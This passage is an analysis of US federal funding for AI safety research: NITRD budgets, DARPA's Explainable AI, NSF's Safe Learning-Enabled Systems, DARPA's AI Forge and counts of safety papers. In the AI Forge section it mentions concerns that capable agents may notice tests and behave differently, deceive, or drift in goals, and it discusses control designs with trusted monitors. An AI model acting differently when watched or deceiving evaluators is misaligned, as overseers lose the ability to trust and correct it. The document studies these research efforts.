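The figures do not form one series. The 2023 request comes from GovWin's market analysis *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022), which puts it nearly 6 percent above the 2022 request and reports that it includes Defense Department work reported for the first time. The 2024 request comes from ExecutiveGov's *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities in Artificial Intelligence*. According to NITRD, the official increase from 2023 to 2024 was 19.2 percent, but comparing these two figures gives about 70 percent, probably because they cover different sets of programs.

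The figures from 2023 actual spending onward, except for the 2024 request, are safer to compare because they come from a single NITRD table. They leave out small supplemental sums. By this count, AI research funding fell by almost 5 percent between fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Congress settled the 2024 budget about ten months after the White House published the 2023 plan, its strongest warning about AI risk, so the plan did not bring an immediate rise in total funding. This finding is limited because the president had sent Congress the 2024 request before the plan came out, and safety research could have grown even as the total fell.

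Nobody can tell from the published budget categories whether funding moved toward AI control after these plans. NITRD divides the money among 12 categories, including education, cybersecurity and high-performance computing, but none is for AI safety. It counts research on how an attacker might exploit flaws in an AI system's goals as core AI, along with machine vision and language algorithms, and puts more general cybersecurity research in another category. NSF's accounts are no more detailed. For fiscal year 2024, NSF reported $635.65 million of AI funding and divided it by directorate, with more than half going to computer science.

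Safety research received about $31 million in 2023 if it made up 1 percent of federal AI research, and about $156 million if it made up 5 percent. The published totals are consistent with either share, and with a large rise or fall between plans. Firm figures exist only for single programs, such as Assured Autonomy, for which DARPA reports $15.7 million in fiscal year 2018 and $17.5 million in 2019. Adding such programs together would give only a partial total, because many small NSF grants on safety have no program of their own.

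### How a plan might help a program it did not start

The evidence so far suggests that the plans led to few, if any, of these safety programs. They may still have affected programs in ways that launch dates don't show, since an official who wants to keep a program, expand it or bring in another agency can cite a White House priority.

In March 2019, a month after the executive order on AI, DARPA asked for 46 percent more for Assured Autonomy than it had budgeted the year before. It attributed the increase to the program's schedule, since researchers were moving on to testing their tools on several kinds of vehicle. In the same part of its budget, DARPA asked for $63.7 million to start three other AI programs, none of them mainly about safety. They were for understanding sequences of events, combining sources of data and speeding up military procedures. If the order made money for AI easier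 to get, DARPA seems to have spent most of it on making AI more useful.

There is better evidence of influence for President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which gave agencies specific tasks on AI. FedScoop, which covers government technology, reported that the administration's AI request for fiscal year 2025 largely reflected the order's priorities, including safety. NITRD's total for that request was 11 percent higher than the amount enacted for 2024. So a White House document can shape what agencies request, at least when it assigns them work. But the subject can shift after the request. The Council's example of a research call that supported the order is from February 2024, when the Department of Energy sought AI models for science, more efficient algorithms and ways to train models on private data.

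A plan could also matter when a program ends. DARPA programs usually last about four years, after which officials must decide whether to replace them. In July 2020 the agency's acting director, Peter Highnam, told reporters that there was "a major issue with the robustness of these technologies," and DARPA was seeking more money for the subject (Breaking Defense, *DARPA Eyes More 2022 Funds To Improve AI Reliability*, 2020). In 2022 DARPA invited proposals for ANSR, a program that combines machine learning with older, rule-based methods to make AI more trustworthy. The 2016 and 2019 plans had both included robustness, which may have made the program easier to justify. However, Highnam's stated reason was technical, and DARPA had been funding related work since 2017.

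A plan seems most likely to help with coordination, because agencies can coordinate cheaply and people from many agencies wrote the plans. NIST runs TrojAI's public contest for IARPA. Four other agencies helped NSF fund the AI Institutes, providing 46 percent of the money in fiscal year 2023. Without them, NSF would have had to fund fewer or smaller institutes. Congress deserves some of the credit, though, because it wrote the institutes into the National AI Initiative Act.

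The institutes also show how easily an agency can attach an old program to a new priority. In July 2025, the month the AI Action Plan came out, NSF announced $100 million for five institutes and a central hub, and said the investment "aligns with" the plan. Three of the five had been running since 2020, and NSF must have begun choosing the winners well before the plan came out. One of the two new institutes, at Brown University, will work on making AI assistants safer and more adaptable, but the round as a whole focuses more on materials, drug discovery and education.

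It is unclear whether such labels protect a program. The best test was fiscal year 2024, when the AI total fell. Funding for the institutes fell much further, from $118.5 million to $69 million, even though they were backed by a statute and included in the strategic plan. About two-thirds of that drop came from the Department of Agriculture, which may have paid for several years of work in 2023.

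## Program histories: DARPA's Explainable AI and NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

It is hard to tell from launch dates and budgets what researchers did with the money, but two programs are documented well enough to examine further. DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program ran from 2017 to 2021 and paid for ways to explain the decisions of machine learning systems. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program opened in 2023 and paid for research on how to guarantee the safety of systems that contain machine learning.

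In both cases the call for proposals came before the nearest strategic plan, and the deadline came after it. DARPA posted its call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), on August 10, 2016. The White House released the first plan that October, and proposals were due on November 1. NSF posted its call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), on February 27, 2023, with a first deadline of May 26, three days after the White House released the 2023 update. Applicants could have borrowed phrases from the plans before submitting, but the agencies had already decided what kind of research to fund.

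Two programs are too few to show the usual effect of federal money, and these two are not a random sample, because both reached a funded call for proposals and many priorities in the strategic plans probably never did. But a detailed history of each program can show whether each step from call to paper happened, in what order, and whether the researchers were already working on the subject.

### How DARPA set up Explainable AI

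DARPA formulated the program in 2015, according to XAITK, the website of the program's software toolkit. The White House task force behind the first plan did not start work until June 2016. DARPA previously called the program Understanding Machine Intelligence, a name that appears in its budget document *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2017).

Explaining AI had once been easier. Early systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, so they could show a user the steps they had taken. Machine learning systems build their own internal representations from data, which usually makes them more accurate and much harder to follow. DARPA wanted to help the people who use such systems, for example an intelligence analyst who has to decide whether an algorithm's recommendation deserves further investigation. It suggested three approaches:

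- **Deep explanation:** change a neural network so that it learns features people can recognize, or train a second network to describe the first one's decisions.
- **Interpretable models:** use methods whose structure people can read, such as short lists of rules or diagrams of cause and effect.
- **Model induction:** treat the model as a black box, vary its inputs, and fit a simpler model that imitates its outputs.

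David Gunning, who had earlier run the DARPA project that produced the Siri voice assistant, managed the program. He and David Aha, who led its evaluation team, described its first year in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). They explained that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted explanations that people could use and wanted to draw on the psychology of explanation.

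A DARPA program manager can supervise researchers far more closely than most grant officers do. DARPA ruled out grants for XAI and used contracts and similar agreements. Teams had to attend six program reviews, report monthly on progress and spending, expect a site visit at least once a year, and hand over their source code. These terms would have made it hard for a professor to take the money and continue an unrelated project under a new title.

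### Money and teams

The program cost $17.4 million in fiscal year 2018, and DARPA budgeted $18.8 million for 2019 and requested $26.1 million for 2020, according to *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019). The three-year total of $62.3 million excludes fiscal years 2017 and 2021, when the program also ran for part of the year.

Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied what makes an explanation effective. Universities led seven of the 11: Berkeley, UCLA, Carnegie Mellon, Oregon State, Rutgers, Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Dallas. Companies and research institutes led the other four, all with university partners. One of these, Charles River Analytics, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million, which it shared with Brown University, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst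 and an engineering firm. The contract was large enough to support several students and staff members for the length of the program.

### What the user studies found

DARPA thought an explanation should be judged only by whether it helped someone. For the first 18 months, each team worked on its own test problem. In the remaining 30 months, the Naval Research Laboratory, the independent evaluator, was to test the teams' systems on common problems. Some involved picking out events of interest in video and other data, and others involved overseeing simulated autonomous vehicles.

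Gunning and Aha describe four conditions for these experiments. People did a task using an explainable system with its explanations turned off, partial, or full, and they also used a leading conventional system that gave no explanations. Suppose people make the right decision 70 percent of the time with the conventional system, 68 percent with the explainable system when its explanations are off, and 75 percent when they are on. The explanations then add seven percentage points, but building the system to be explainable lowers accuracy by two, so the net gain is five.

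About 12,700 people took part in the XAI program's user studies, 1,900 of them with a researcher guiding the session, according to slides by DARPA's Matt Turek, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The mental effort of interpreting them could also make people perform worse.

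Turek gives no effect sizes, so the size of the benefits is unclear. The findings do show that users' preferences are a poor measure of an explanation's value, since people may like explanations that don't improve their decisions. For AI control, the most encouraging result is that explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, because that is when a human overseer most needs to notice a problem.

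Some teams found uses that DARPA had not emphasized in the call. Berkeley researchers used explanation methods to check whether an image classifier relied on the right part of a picture, and raised its accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 percent in distinguishing similar aircraft. Carnegie Mellon researchers worked with IARPA's TrojAI program to build a tool for finding classifiers that an attacker had tampered with during training. As of September 2020, a person using this tool did better than the automated systems.

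DARPA was less successful at making user studies normal practice. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 97 papers that tested explanations on people, and puts the share of explainable-AI evaluations that involve people at only about 20 percent. We do not know what the share would have been without the program. Still, DARPA could require user studies only from its contractors, and most researchers outside the program evidently felt free to skip them.

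### Did DARPA start a field or join one?

*Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a review of research on how to present explanations, describes explainable AI as a subfield that DARPA first formalized in 2017. Eight days after DARPA posted its funding call, *A new research trend?* (2016), from McGill University in Montreal, reported that the agency wanted to fund explainable AI. The call thus sent a signal to researchers, even outside the United States, long before any money arrived, although a news item does not show that anyone changed projects.

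The call is good evidence that the field of explainable AI already existed. DARPA cited work on explaining AI systems that went back to 1975, and its reference list includes a 2006 conference paper called "Building explainable artificial intelligence systems," so the name was already in use. The machine learning research that DARPA presented as promising was mostly from 2014 to 2016. One example was a method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin for explaining the predictions of any classifier, published the same year as the call. Gunning and Aha link the growth of explainability research to the growing use of opaque models.

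Several of the winners had contributed to that earlier work. Trevor Darrell, who led the Berkeley team, co-wrote a 2016 paper on generating visual explanations that DARPA cited in the call. DARPA also cited a 2016 paper on finding readable structure in images of people, co-written by Song-Chun Zhu, who led the UCLA team. Margaret Burnett of Oregon State co-wrote a 2015 study of how to explain a simple text classifier to its users, which DARPA used as its model for designing an explanation interface. For these three, the program looks more like support for an existing interest than redirection. It may still have led to much more research than they would otherwise have done, because they might not have been able to fund work on this scale from other sources.

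Other projects are harder to classify. Carnegie Mellon's team was trying to make reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error, explainable. Gunning and Aha list among its methods a physics simulator that can be built into a learning system. Such a system may well be easier to understand, but a laboratory could have written the same paper for a robotics program. To tell whether the group changed its research or only relabelled it, we would need to know what it had planned before the call for proposals.

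Counting papers on "explainable AI" before and after 2016 would not show how far DARPA moved academic work toward the subject. DARPA helped popularize the phrase, so some later papers would use it where earlier ones would have said "interpretable" or "transparent." Neural networks were also spreading into medicine, finance and other fields, which gave researchers a reason to study explanations whether or not DARPA funded them. The evidence suggests that DARPA joined a small field, enlarged it, and gave many people a common name for it.

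### From explanations to the internals of large models

Much of XAI has little to do with studying how large models work internally. A simple model that approximates a black box may reveal nothing about the black box's mechanism, and an explanation can satisfy a user without accurately describing what the system did. That would be a serious weakness in a tool for detecting when a system is hiding something.

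But some teams did look inside networks, and asked questions much like those that interpretability researchers now ask about language models. The Raytheon BBN team, whose partners included MIT, matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could justify calling an object a bicycle. The Charles River team searched a network's internal representation for concepts that people use, then included or removed each concept to see how the output changed. Carnegie Mellon researchers worked on tracing a system's behavior to the training examples that had influenced it most.

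The resemblance does not prove that today's methods came from the program, because this line of research was already under way. DARPA's call cited a 2014 method for visualizing a network's layers, and Raytheon BBN's approach built on a 2015 paper about neurons that detect objects. XAI probably helped to sustain this research.

XAI may have had a more lasting effect through the people it trained than through the methods it produced. Jonathan Dodge, Andrew Anderson and Burnett co-wrote a 2018 study of how people explain the play of AI agents, part of Oregon State's work for XAI. All three also co-wrote a later study, by Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, that tested explanations on 69 participants. By then Dodge was at Penn State, and Anderson had an affiliation with IBM Research. So members of at least one XAI group took the subject to other institutions, as one would expect if funding changes a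 field partly by training people. A fuller test would follow the students from all 12 teams and compare them with students from teams whose proposals DARPA rejected.

### NSF's partnership with Open Philanthropy

NSF ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with two private partners, Open Philanthropy (a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures (the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz).

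NSF planned to award $20 million, half in fiscal year 2023 and half in 2024. It did not specify in the call how much each funder would contribute. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. If the partners contributed nothing else, they paid a quarter of the planned total and NSF paid the other $15 million.

The effect of the $5 million depends on what NSF would have done without it. If NSF would have spent its $15 million on other computer science, each private dollar brought three federal dollars into safety research. If NSF had meant to fund the program anyway, the gift made it a third larger. The published documents fit either account. They give less support to the idea that a White House plan was responsible for the program. The 2019 plan included a safety strategy, but NSF doesn't mention it when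 describing the program's purpose, although a missing citation is only weak evidence that the plan had no influence.

NSF let its two partners observe the review process and read the reviews with the reviewers' names removed, but NSF staff chose which proposals to fund. The partners' employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid.

### What NSF asked for

A learning-enabled system, in NSF's sense, is any system with a machine learning component, such as a self-driving car or a medical device. Applicants had to show how they would make the whole system safe, and not only the learned part. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked any of four sections:

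- **Components:** the learned parts of the system, and why they suit it.
- **Rationale:** a plain-language account of what "safe" means for this system, precise enough to prove or test.
- **Safety plan:** the conditions under which the system should be safe, and a method for establishing how far it is.
- **Validation:** a plan to check the method through simulation, prototypes and work with actual systems.

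NSF offered up to $800,000 over three years for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million over four years for larger ones. The larger projects had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

These rules made it difficult to crudely relabel other work as safety research. NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system more accurate, and projects that applied existing machine learning methods without dealing with safety. But a group that already worked on the safety of self-driving cars could apply without changing its research. Because NSF told applicants to begin their titles with "SLES," a project's title is not evidence that its researchers had changed direction.

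Research on both interpretability and alignment fit NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. NSF noted that developers may sometimes need new ways to reverse-engineer trained models to find unexpected behavior that black-box tests would miss. It also wanted to prevent systems from "competently achieving unintended objectives," that is, skillfully pursuing the wrong goal. AI control in the specialists' sense fit less well, because NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. NSF probably meant outside attackers, but a researcher who wanted to treat the AI system itself as a possible adversary might reasonably have wondered whether to apply.

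### Who won

NSF announced 11 projects in the first round, worth $10.9 million in total, or about $1 million each. NSF describes them as follows.

| Universities | Subject |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin-Madison | Detecting data unlike what a system normally sees |
| Princeton | A supervisor that monitors robots and intervenes when needed |
| Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Power systems during rare or unexpected events |
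| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning |
| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning with precise safety constraints |
| Harvard | Checks and fail-safes for generative AI |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt to unknown obstacles |
| Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Balancing safety against learning in unknown environments |
| Virginia | Stress tests for self-driving car software |
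| Nebraska-Lincoln, Augusta | Safety assessment of autonomous systems |
| UCLA, Illinois | Safety constraints on AI that generates sequences |

Only the Harvard project and the joint UCLA-Illinois project are mainly about generative AI. Most of the others concern robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning, and none of NSF's summaries mentions interpreting a model's internal logic. This may be partly because ChatGPT had been public for less than six months when proposals were due, so many university groups had not had time to build up work on language models.

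Two of the projects resemble AI control in structure. The Princeton supervisor would watch what a robot does and step in to keep it safe. The Illinois and South Carolina project takes its name from Simplex, an older control engineering design in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a more capable one gets near danger. Some AI control researchers similarly use a weaker, trusted model to watch a stronger, untrusted one. However, the engineers are guarding against mistakes rather than against a system that might try to get around the monitor.

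The subjects of the awards suggest that many of the winners were already working on safety. Researchers from the community that formed around DARPA's Assured Autonomy program would have been strong candidates for NSF's money. If they won much of it, NSF became a second funder for an existing field and probably redirected few people. The two generative AI projects are the most likely to have redirected researchers, because theorists may have moved to a new kind of system to do them.

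An evaluator could check this by comparing the methods and references in each project's papers with those in the same researchers' work from before 2023. These papers should be identifiable because NSF requires grantees to acknowledge NSF and its partners in what they publish. NSF also requires a short public report on results within 120 days after a grant ends, so reports for three-year projects that began in late 2023 would be due in late 2026 or early 2027.

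### After the first rounds

NSF had scheduled a second round with a deadline of January 16, 2024, and the call covered no later years. NSF has since archived the call and the program's web page. The work continues for now. One award, supported by the NSF and Open Philanthropy partnership, runs until July 2027, according to Grant Engine, a commercial grant database. The award's researchers are testing safety methods on small self-driving race cars.

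The 2023 plan came out between the program's announcement and its second deadline. NSF could have cited the plan's warning about AI risk to extend the program beyond 2024, but the archived call still ends with the two rounds NSF had already planned. The lack of an extension matters most for students, because someone who began a five-year doctorate on one of the three-year awards would have had to find other funding for the last two years, and might have had to change subjects to get it.

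## A program under way: AI Forge and the 2025 AI Action Plan

AI Forge is the clearest case so far of a White House document leading an agency to start a program on AI interpretability and control. The AI Action Plan recommended the program in July 2025, and DARPA quoted that recommendation in the research guide it published in June 2026. But as of late November 2026, the program's website still showed no funded research.

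### From the plan to a call for proposals

The evidence of influence is much stronger for AI Forge than for GARD or Explainable AI, which DARPA was already preparing before the nearest strategic plan came out. For AI Forge, DARPA adopted the Action Plan's three subjects (interpretability, control and adversarial robustness) and both partners the plan named. DARPA also credits conversations with the people who wrote the plan. It had funded interpretability and robustness before, so it might have started new work on both without any plan, but it probably would not have arrived at this exact combination of subjects and partners by chance.

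| Date | Step | Months after the plan |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The White House recommends the program | 0 |
| January 2026 | Workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies | 6 |
| June 1, 2026 | DARPA publishes its research guide and a request for information | 10 |
| June 22, 2026 | The request closes, with nearly 130 responses | 11 |
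| August 24, 2026 | Reported deadline for the first funding cycle | 13 |
| Late November 2026 | A second research agenda is online, with no awards listed | 16 |

DARPA's guide does not name the eight frontier AI companies, the ones that build the most capable models. The August deadline comes from a commercial grant listing for the program. It is consistent with *AI Forge Research Forum*, where GovSignals, which runs the program's website, announced in late August that the first cycle had closed.

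DARPA overstates the response to its request for information when it calls it a "nationwide academic mobilization." In the request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA offered no money and asked for at most eight pages on each university's expertise, facilities and past work. It accepted only one response per university, which a senior official had to authorize. At the University of Colorado Boulder, according to a staff notice titled *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, the central research office collected descriptions of relevant work and wrote the response for everyone.

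The responses are good evidence that the White House's priority reached research offices across the country, but poor evidence that any professor changed subjects. DARPA asked universities to describe what they already did under three new headings, which came close to inviting them to relabel existing work. It also asked each university to rank the three subjects by interest. If DARPA published the rankings, they would show whether universities wanted to work on control or mostly on robustness, which many of them already studied.

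In late August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions. They include all seven universities that led teams in DARPA's Explainable AI program and 12 of the 15 that won money in the first round of NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Some overlap is inevitable in a list this long, but it means the most likely winners include groups that have had federal funding for years. Stanford and Princeton are not on the list, and neither university nor DARPA seems to have explained why.

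### How the program works

DARPA and NSF's partner in AI Forge is a NIST center that was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the administration began replacing "AI" with "super intelligence." According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and tests their systems for national security risks. It therefore brings to the program existing relationships with companies whose models university researchers would like to study.

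A nonprofit, Riverside Research, administers the program. GovSignals describes a funding cycle that runs as follows:

1. Riverside Research sends a call for proposals to the universities in the forum.
2. Each university may submit one five-page abstract, on one challenge.
3. A Governing Council invites some of the teams to present at a Pitch Day, then picks the winners.
4. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
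5. The team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

New calls should follow about every six months. Because each university can submit only one abstract, its administrators must first choose among competing groups. They will probably favor a group with a strong record in the subject over a professor who wants to move into it.

AI Forge's 12-month award term has a similar effect. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards lasted three or four years, and DARPA's Explainable AI contracts lasted about four. Twelve months is too short to complete a doctorate, and although a team could win awards in several cycles, it could not count on that when admitting a student. A professor would also have little time to recruit people or learn a new field. The lead researcher must spend at least 20 percent of working time on the project, which leaves up to four days a week for the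 laboratory's existing work. AI Forge therefore looks better suited to speeding up established groups than to bringing new people into the field.

Computing power, which university groups often lack, may matter more than the money. When it announced the program, DARPA promised to combine academic talent with "frontier-scale compute, models, and expertise." According to GovSignals, researchers in the first cycle were to get cloud access and estimate the computing or model credits they needed. These costs do not count toward the main budget total and have no fixed ceiling.

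But who benefits will depend on the kind of access. Credits for querying a company's model are enough to test how an AI agent behaves. Studying a model's internal mechanisms requires its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, which companies usually keep secret. Unless companies agree to give more access, much of the interpretability work will have to use models whose weights anyone can download.

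### What researchers would work on

DARPA set out 15 challenges in June, five for each subject. Those on control cover a system's whole life, from how developers train it to how operators stop it when something goes wrong. DARPA wants secure containment, provenance records, models that ask for help when unsure, and ways to correct an agent while it is running. The fifth control challenge is about evaluation. DARPA is concerned that capable agents may notice they are in a test and behave differently, so good results would not predict their behavior in use. It wants tests for deception and for gradual changes in an agent's goals, which puts this challenge close to AI control in the specialists' narrow sense.

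DARPA planned to revise the list every six months and has already done so. In late November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* showed a second agenda with nine challenges instead of the original 15. Three of the nine are on control: keeping agents within authorized bounds, checking that people can still steer them as objectives change, and controlling AI systems that do research and experiments on their own. The last is closer to the 2016 task force's concern about recursive self-improvement than anything in the Action Plan's section on the subject. A new fourth heading, AI assurance, covers checking AI-generated science and justifying continued trust in a system.

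The list of challenges changes twice a year, so a group that prepared a project on one of the June challenges may find by the next cycle that the challenge has merged with another or disappeared. Established laboratories can rewrite a proposal in a few weeks, but the list gives little assurance to someone deciding whether to spend years learning a new field.

The second agenda is also evidence that a program can outlast the priority that created it. The July 2026 budget memo left out all three of AI Forge's subjects, but the program continued.

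### Money and awards

DARPA gives no total budget in its guide, its request for information or its announcement of the program. In June DARPA expected "several" awards each year, worth from $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the first call capped each project at $1.5 million including overhead, according to GovSignals.

If "several" means as many as ten, awards at that cap would cost $15 million a year, plus computing. That is less than the $17.4 million DARPA spent on Explainable AI in fiscal year 2018, and about 0.5 percent of what Congress enacted for all federal AI research in fiscal year 2024. Each award would still be substantial for its recipient, since NSF's larger Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects could receive the same $1.5 million only over four years.

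No project is publicly known to have received money. In late August the website's counters showed no active projects and no published outcomes, as expected only days after the reported deadline. Three months later the home page had a new agenda but still listed no awards. This is weak evidence that none had been made, because the same page still listed a schedule as coming "on October 23rd," a month after that date had passed. Riverside Research may have chosen winners or signed subcontracts without anyone updating the site.

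### The rest of the Action Plan

AI Forge is one of the plan's 103 recommendations. As of late August 2026, the Wilson Center counted seven as completed and 33 as not publicly verifiable. Agencies may have carried out some of those 33 without publishing anything, especially on national security.

The auditors do not mention AI Forge in their published discussion, but the program illustrates how much an assessment of the plan depends on what is measured. The plan asked DARPA to launch a program. DARPA has a guide, partners, an administrator and a completed call for proposals, so it has arguably done what the plan asked, although no researchers have been paid yet. The auditors recommend that next year's review assess results instead, such as whether researchers have gained access to the resources the plan promised.

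By that standard, the plan's best record in academic research is on shared computing. The National AI Research Resource has supported 6,000 students in addition to its research teams, with contributions from 13 federal agencies and 28 private organizations. Some of those teams may study interpretability, but the resource is open to many kinds of AI research. It began before the Action Plan, so only its later growth can be due to the plan. The auditors found no sign of the new financial market for computing power that the plan proposed. The center at NIST has published several evaluations of Chinese AI models, but the public record does not show whether other agencies use the evaluations.

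### Sixteen months in a fast-moving field

DARPA can work much faster than this. At a Pitch Day on AI and biotechnology in December 2024, it chose 42 projects from 77 presenters and was able to sign agreements the same day. More than two-thirds of the winners had never worked with the agency before. AI Forge may have moved more slowly because DARPA had to bring in companies, intelligence agencies and a new administrator before it could invite proposals.

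AI Forge looks slow next to the Genesis Mission, which began four months after the Action Plan. By the following July, five teams at the University of Texas at Austin alone had won Genesis Mission awards, as Irving (2026) reported in *Department of Energy's New AI-for-Science 'Genesis Mission' Awards Funding*. In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first year's total at 297 projects. Unlike AI Forge, the Genesis Mission could work through the department's existing national laboratories and grant offices. Even so, the difference suggests that a priority moves faster when the White House sets a target and a reporting requirement for it.

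The systems that AI Forge researchers are supposed to control have become more capable since the Action Plan. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, the length would have grown roughly twentyfold in the 16 months since the plan.

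A single 12-month project would span another tenfold increase if the trend held. A team that started by studying agents capable of 27 hours of skilled work would finish when agents could do about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The delay does the most harm to research that depends most on current models, including much of interpretability. A study of how one model represents uncertainty could be out of date before it appears, but a proof that a contained program cannot reach a network may hold however capable the program becomes, if its assumptions still apply.

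### What the national-security framing adds, and whom it excludes

DARPA justifies the program by arguing that its challenges "lack immediate commercial payoff" and that industry therefore neglects them. This argument is more convincing for some challenges than for others. Few commercial customers need an agent that can work across several levels of classified information without leaking between them, but any company that sells AI agents has good reason to keep them within their permissions and correct them when they go wrong. Eight such companies helped choose the challenges, and they may have pointed to real gaps in their own research or to work they would be glad to have the government pay for.

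The defense connection has advantages that a civilian program might lack. The forum's 13 government sponsors include the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and IARPA, all of which can supply realistic problems and may eventually use the results. Military planners are also used to assuming that someone will try to defeat their safeguards, which suits control research. The results should be public, because the projects count as fundamental research and the program asks teams to release their work under permissive open-source licenses, so a civilian hospital or a rival laboratory could use it too.

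Citizenship is a more serious restriction. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project, according to GovSignals. Someone on a work visa can serve as technical lead but needs approval before the pitch stage, and permanent residents must file a separate justification and identity documents. American computer science departments recruit many of their students and young professors from abroad, so these rules will restrict many of the people who are choosing what to specialize in. Some eligible researchers will also decline to work for the military.

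Only US universities and military academies can apply, which excludes the national laboratories. An independent AI safety group would have to join as a university's subcontractor or consultant.

DARPA's framing also settles some questions in advance. On systems that keep learning after release, DARPA "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks," and asks researchers to make such systems secure. It also wants containment and correction that do not slow a mission. These requirements are reasonable for a military customer, but a researcher who suspects that some systems are too hard to control to be worth deploying would struggle to fit a project to test that under any of the 15 challenges.

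## Publication counts: how interpretability and safety research grew, and who paid for it

Researchers publish far more on AI safety now than they did in 2016, and at the main machine learning conferences the sharpest rise came just after the 2023 plan. But ChatGPT came out a few months before the plan, and American output has grown more slowly than other leading countries' output. No one seems to have published a count of how many of the papers the federal government paid for.

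### How researchers count safety papers

AI safety has no standard subject category in research databases, so anyone counting papers must first decide which ones qualify as safety research, and the results depend heavily on that decision.

Toner and Acharya (2022), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used citations to find AI safety research in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. CSET groups the world's papers into clusters based on how they cite one another. Toner and Acharya looked for clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5 percent used terms such as "adversarial example" or "reward learning." They found 42 and kept eight after reading samples of the papers. Three of the eight, with 6,154 papers, were mostly about robustness, and two, with 5,004, were about interpretability. The other three,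 with 4,039, were about reward learning, in which a system infers what people want from it. Relabelling distorts a citation-based count less than it distorts a keyword search, because a relabelled paper will usually still cite its old literature.

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a much broader definition that includes robustness, explainability, alignment, biased outputs and the "monitoring and control of AI systems," so a study of gender bias in hiring software counts as safety research. Its staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, wrote rules that roughly reproduced their judgments, and used the rules to train a classifier. They then ran the classifier on English-language AI articles. ETO published its first results in *The state of global AI safety research*, updated them in *Still a drop in the bucket*, and has since extended the data to 2024.

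Two counts from 2026 cover only papers accepted at major conferences, and use language models to classify them by title and abstract. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, covered ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covered the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Both use a narrow definition of AI safety, centered on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems, and put work on the reliability of simpler models in a separate category. When Silva and Oduro checked their classifications with a second model, its answers matched 98 percent of the initial decisions to keep or drop a paper, and 85 percent of those on whether safety was a main aim.

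| Count | Years | Safety papers | Share of papers examined | Last year's output relative to first | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Mostly 2010s | 15,197 | Under 1% | Not given | Largest in all three areas |
| ETO, first edition | 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 2% | 4.2 times | 40% |
| ETO, second edition | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 2% | 4.1 times | 30% |
| ETO, current edition | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | About 3% | US only: 1.7 times | 21% |
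| Silva and Oduro | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% | 38 times | Not given |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% | 111 times | Not given |

The total and overall share for ETO's current edition are estimates, worked out from its American figures.

Most of the apparent halving of the US share in ETO's data may not be real. The earlier edition's figures imply about 13,500 American articles for 2018 to 2023 (30% of 45,000), while the current edition lists only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. American output was growing, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number. ETO improved its data on authors' affiliations between the two editions, as it explains in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, so they are not comparable. The US share probably did fall somewhat, since *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications,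 2000-2025* (2025) finds that the American and European shares of all AI research have fallen since 2000.

### After the 2016 plan

Toner and Acharya found almost no robustness papers in their clusters before 2014. Growth began slowly around 2015 and accelerated around 2017, within months of the first strategic plan.

The timing fits a scientific discovery better. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network misidentify it. A 2015 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation, and by the time of the CSET study it had more than 6,000 citations. Other researchers could repeat and extend these experiments without waiting for a grant. Federal money could hardly have arrived in time to start the boom, because an agency that opened a grant competition in early 2017 would probably not have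 seen papers from it before 2018.

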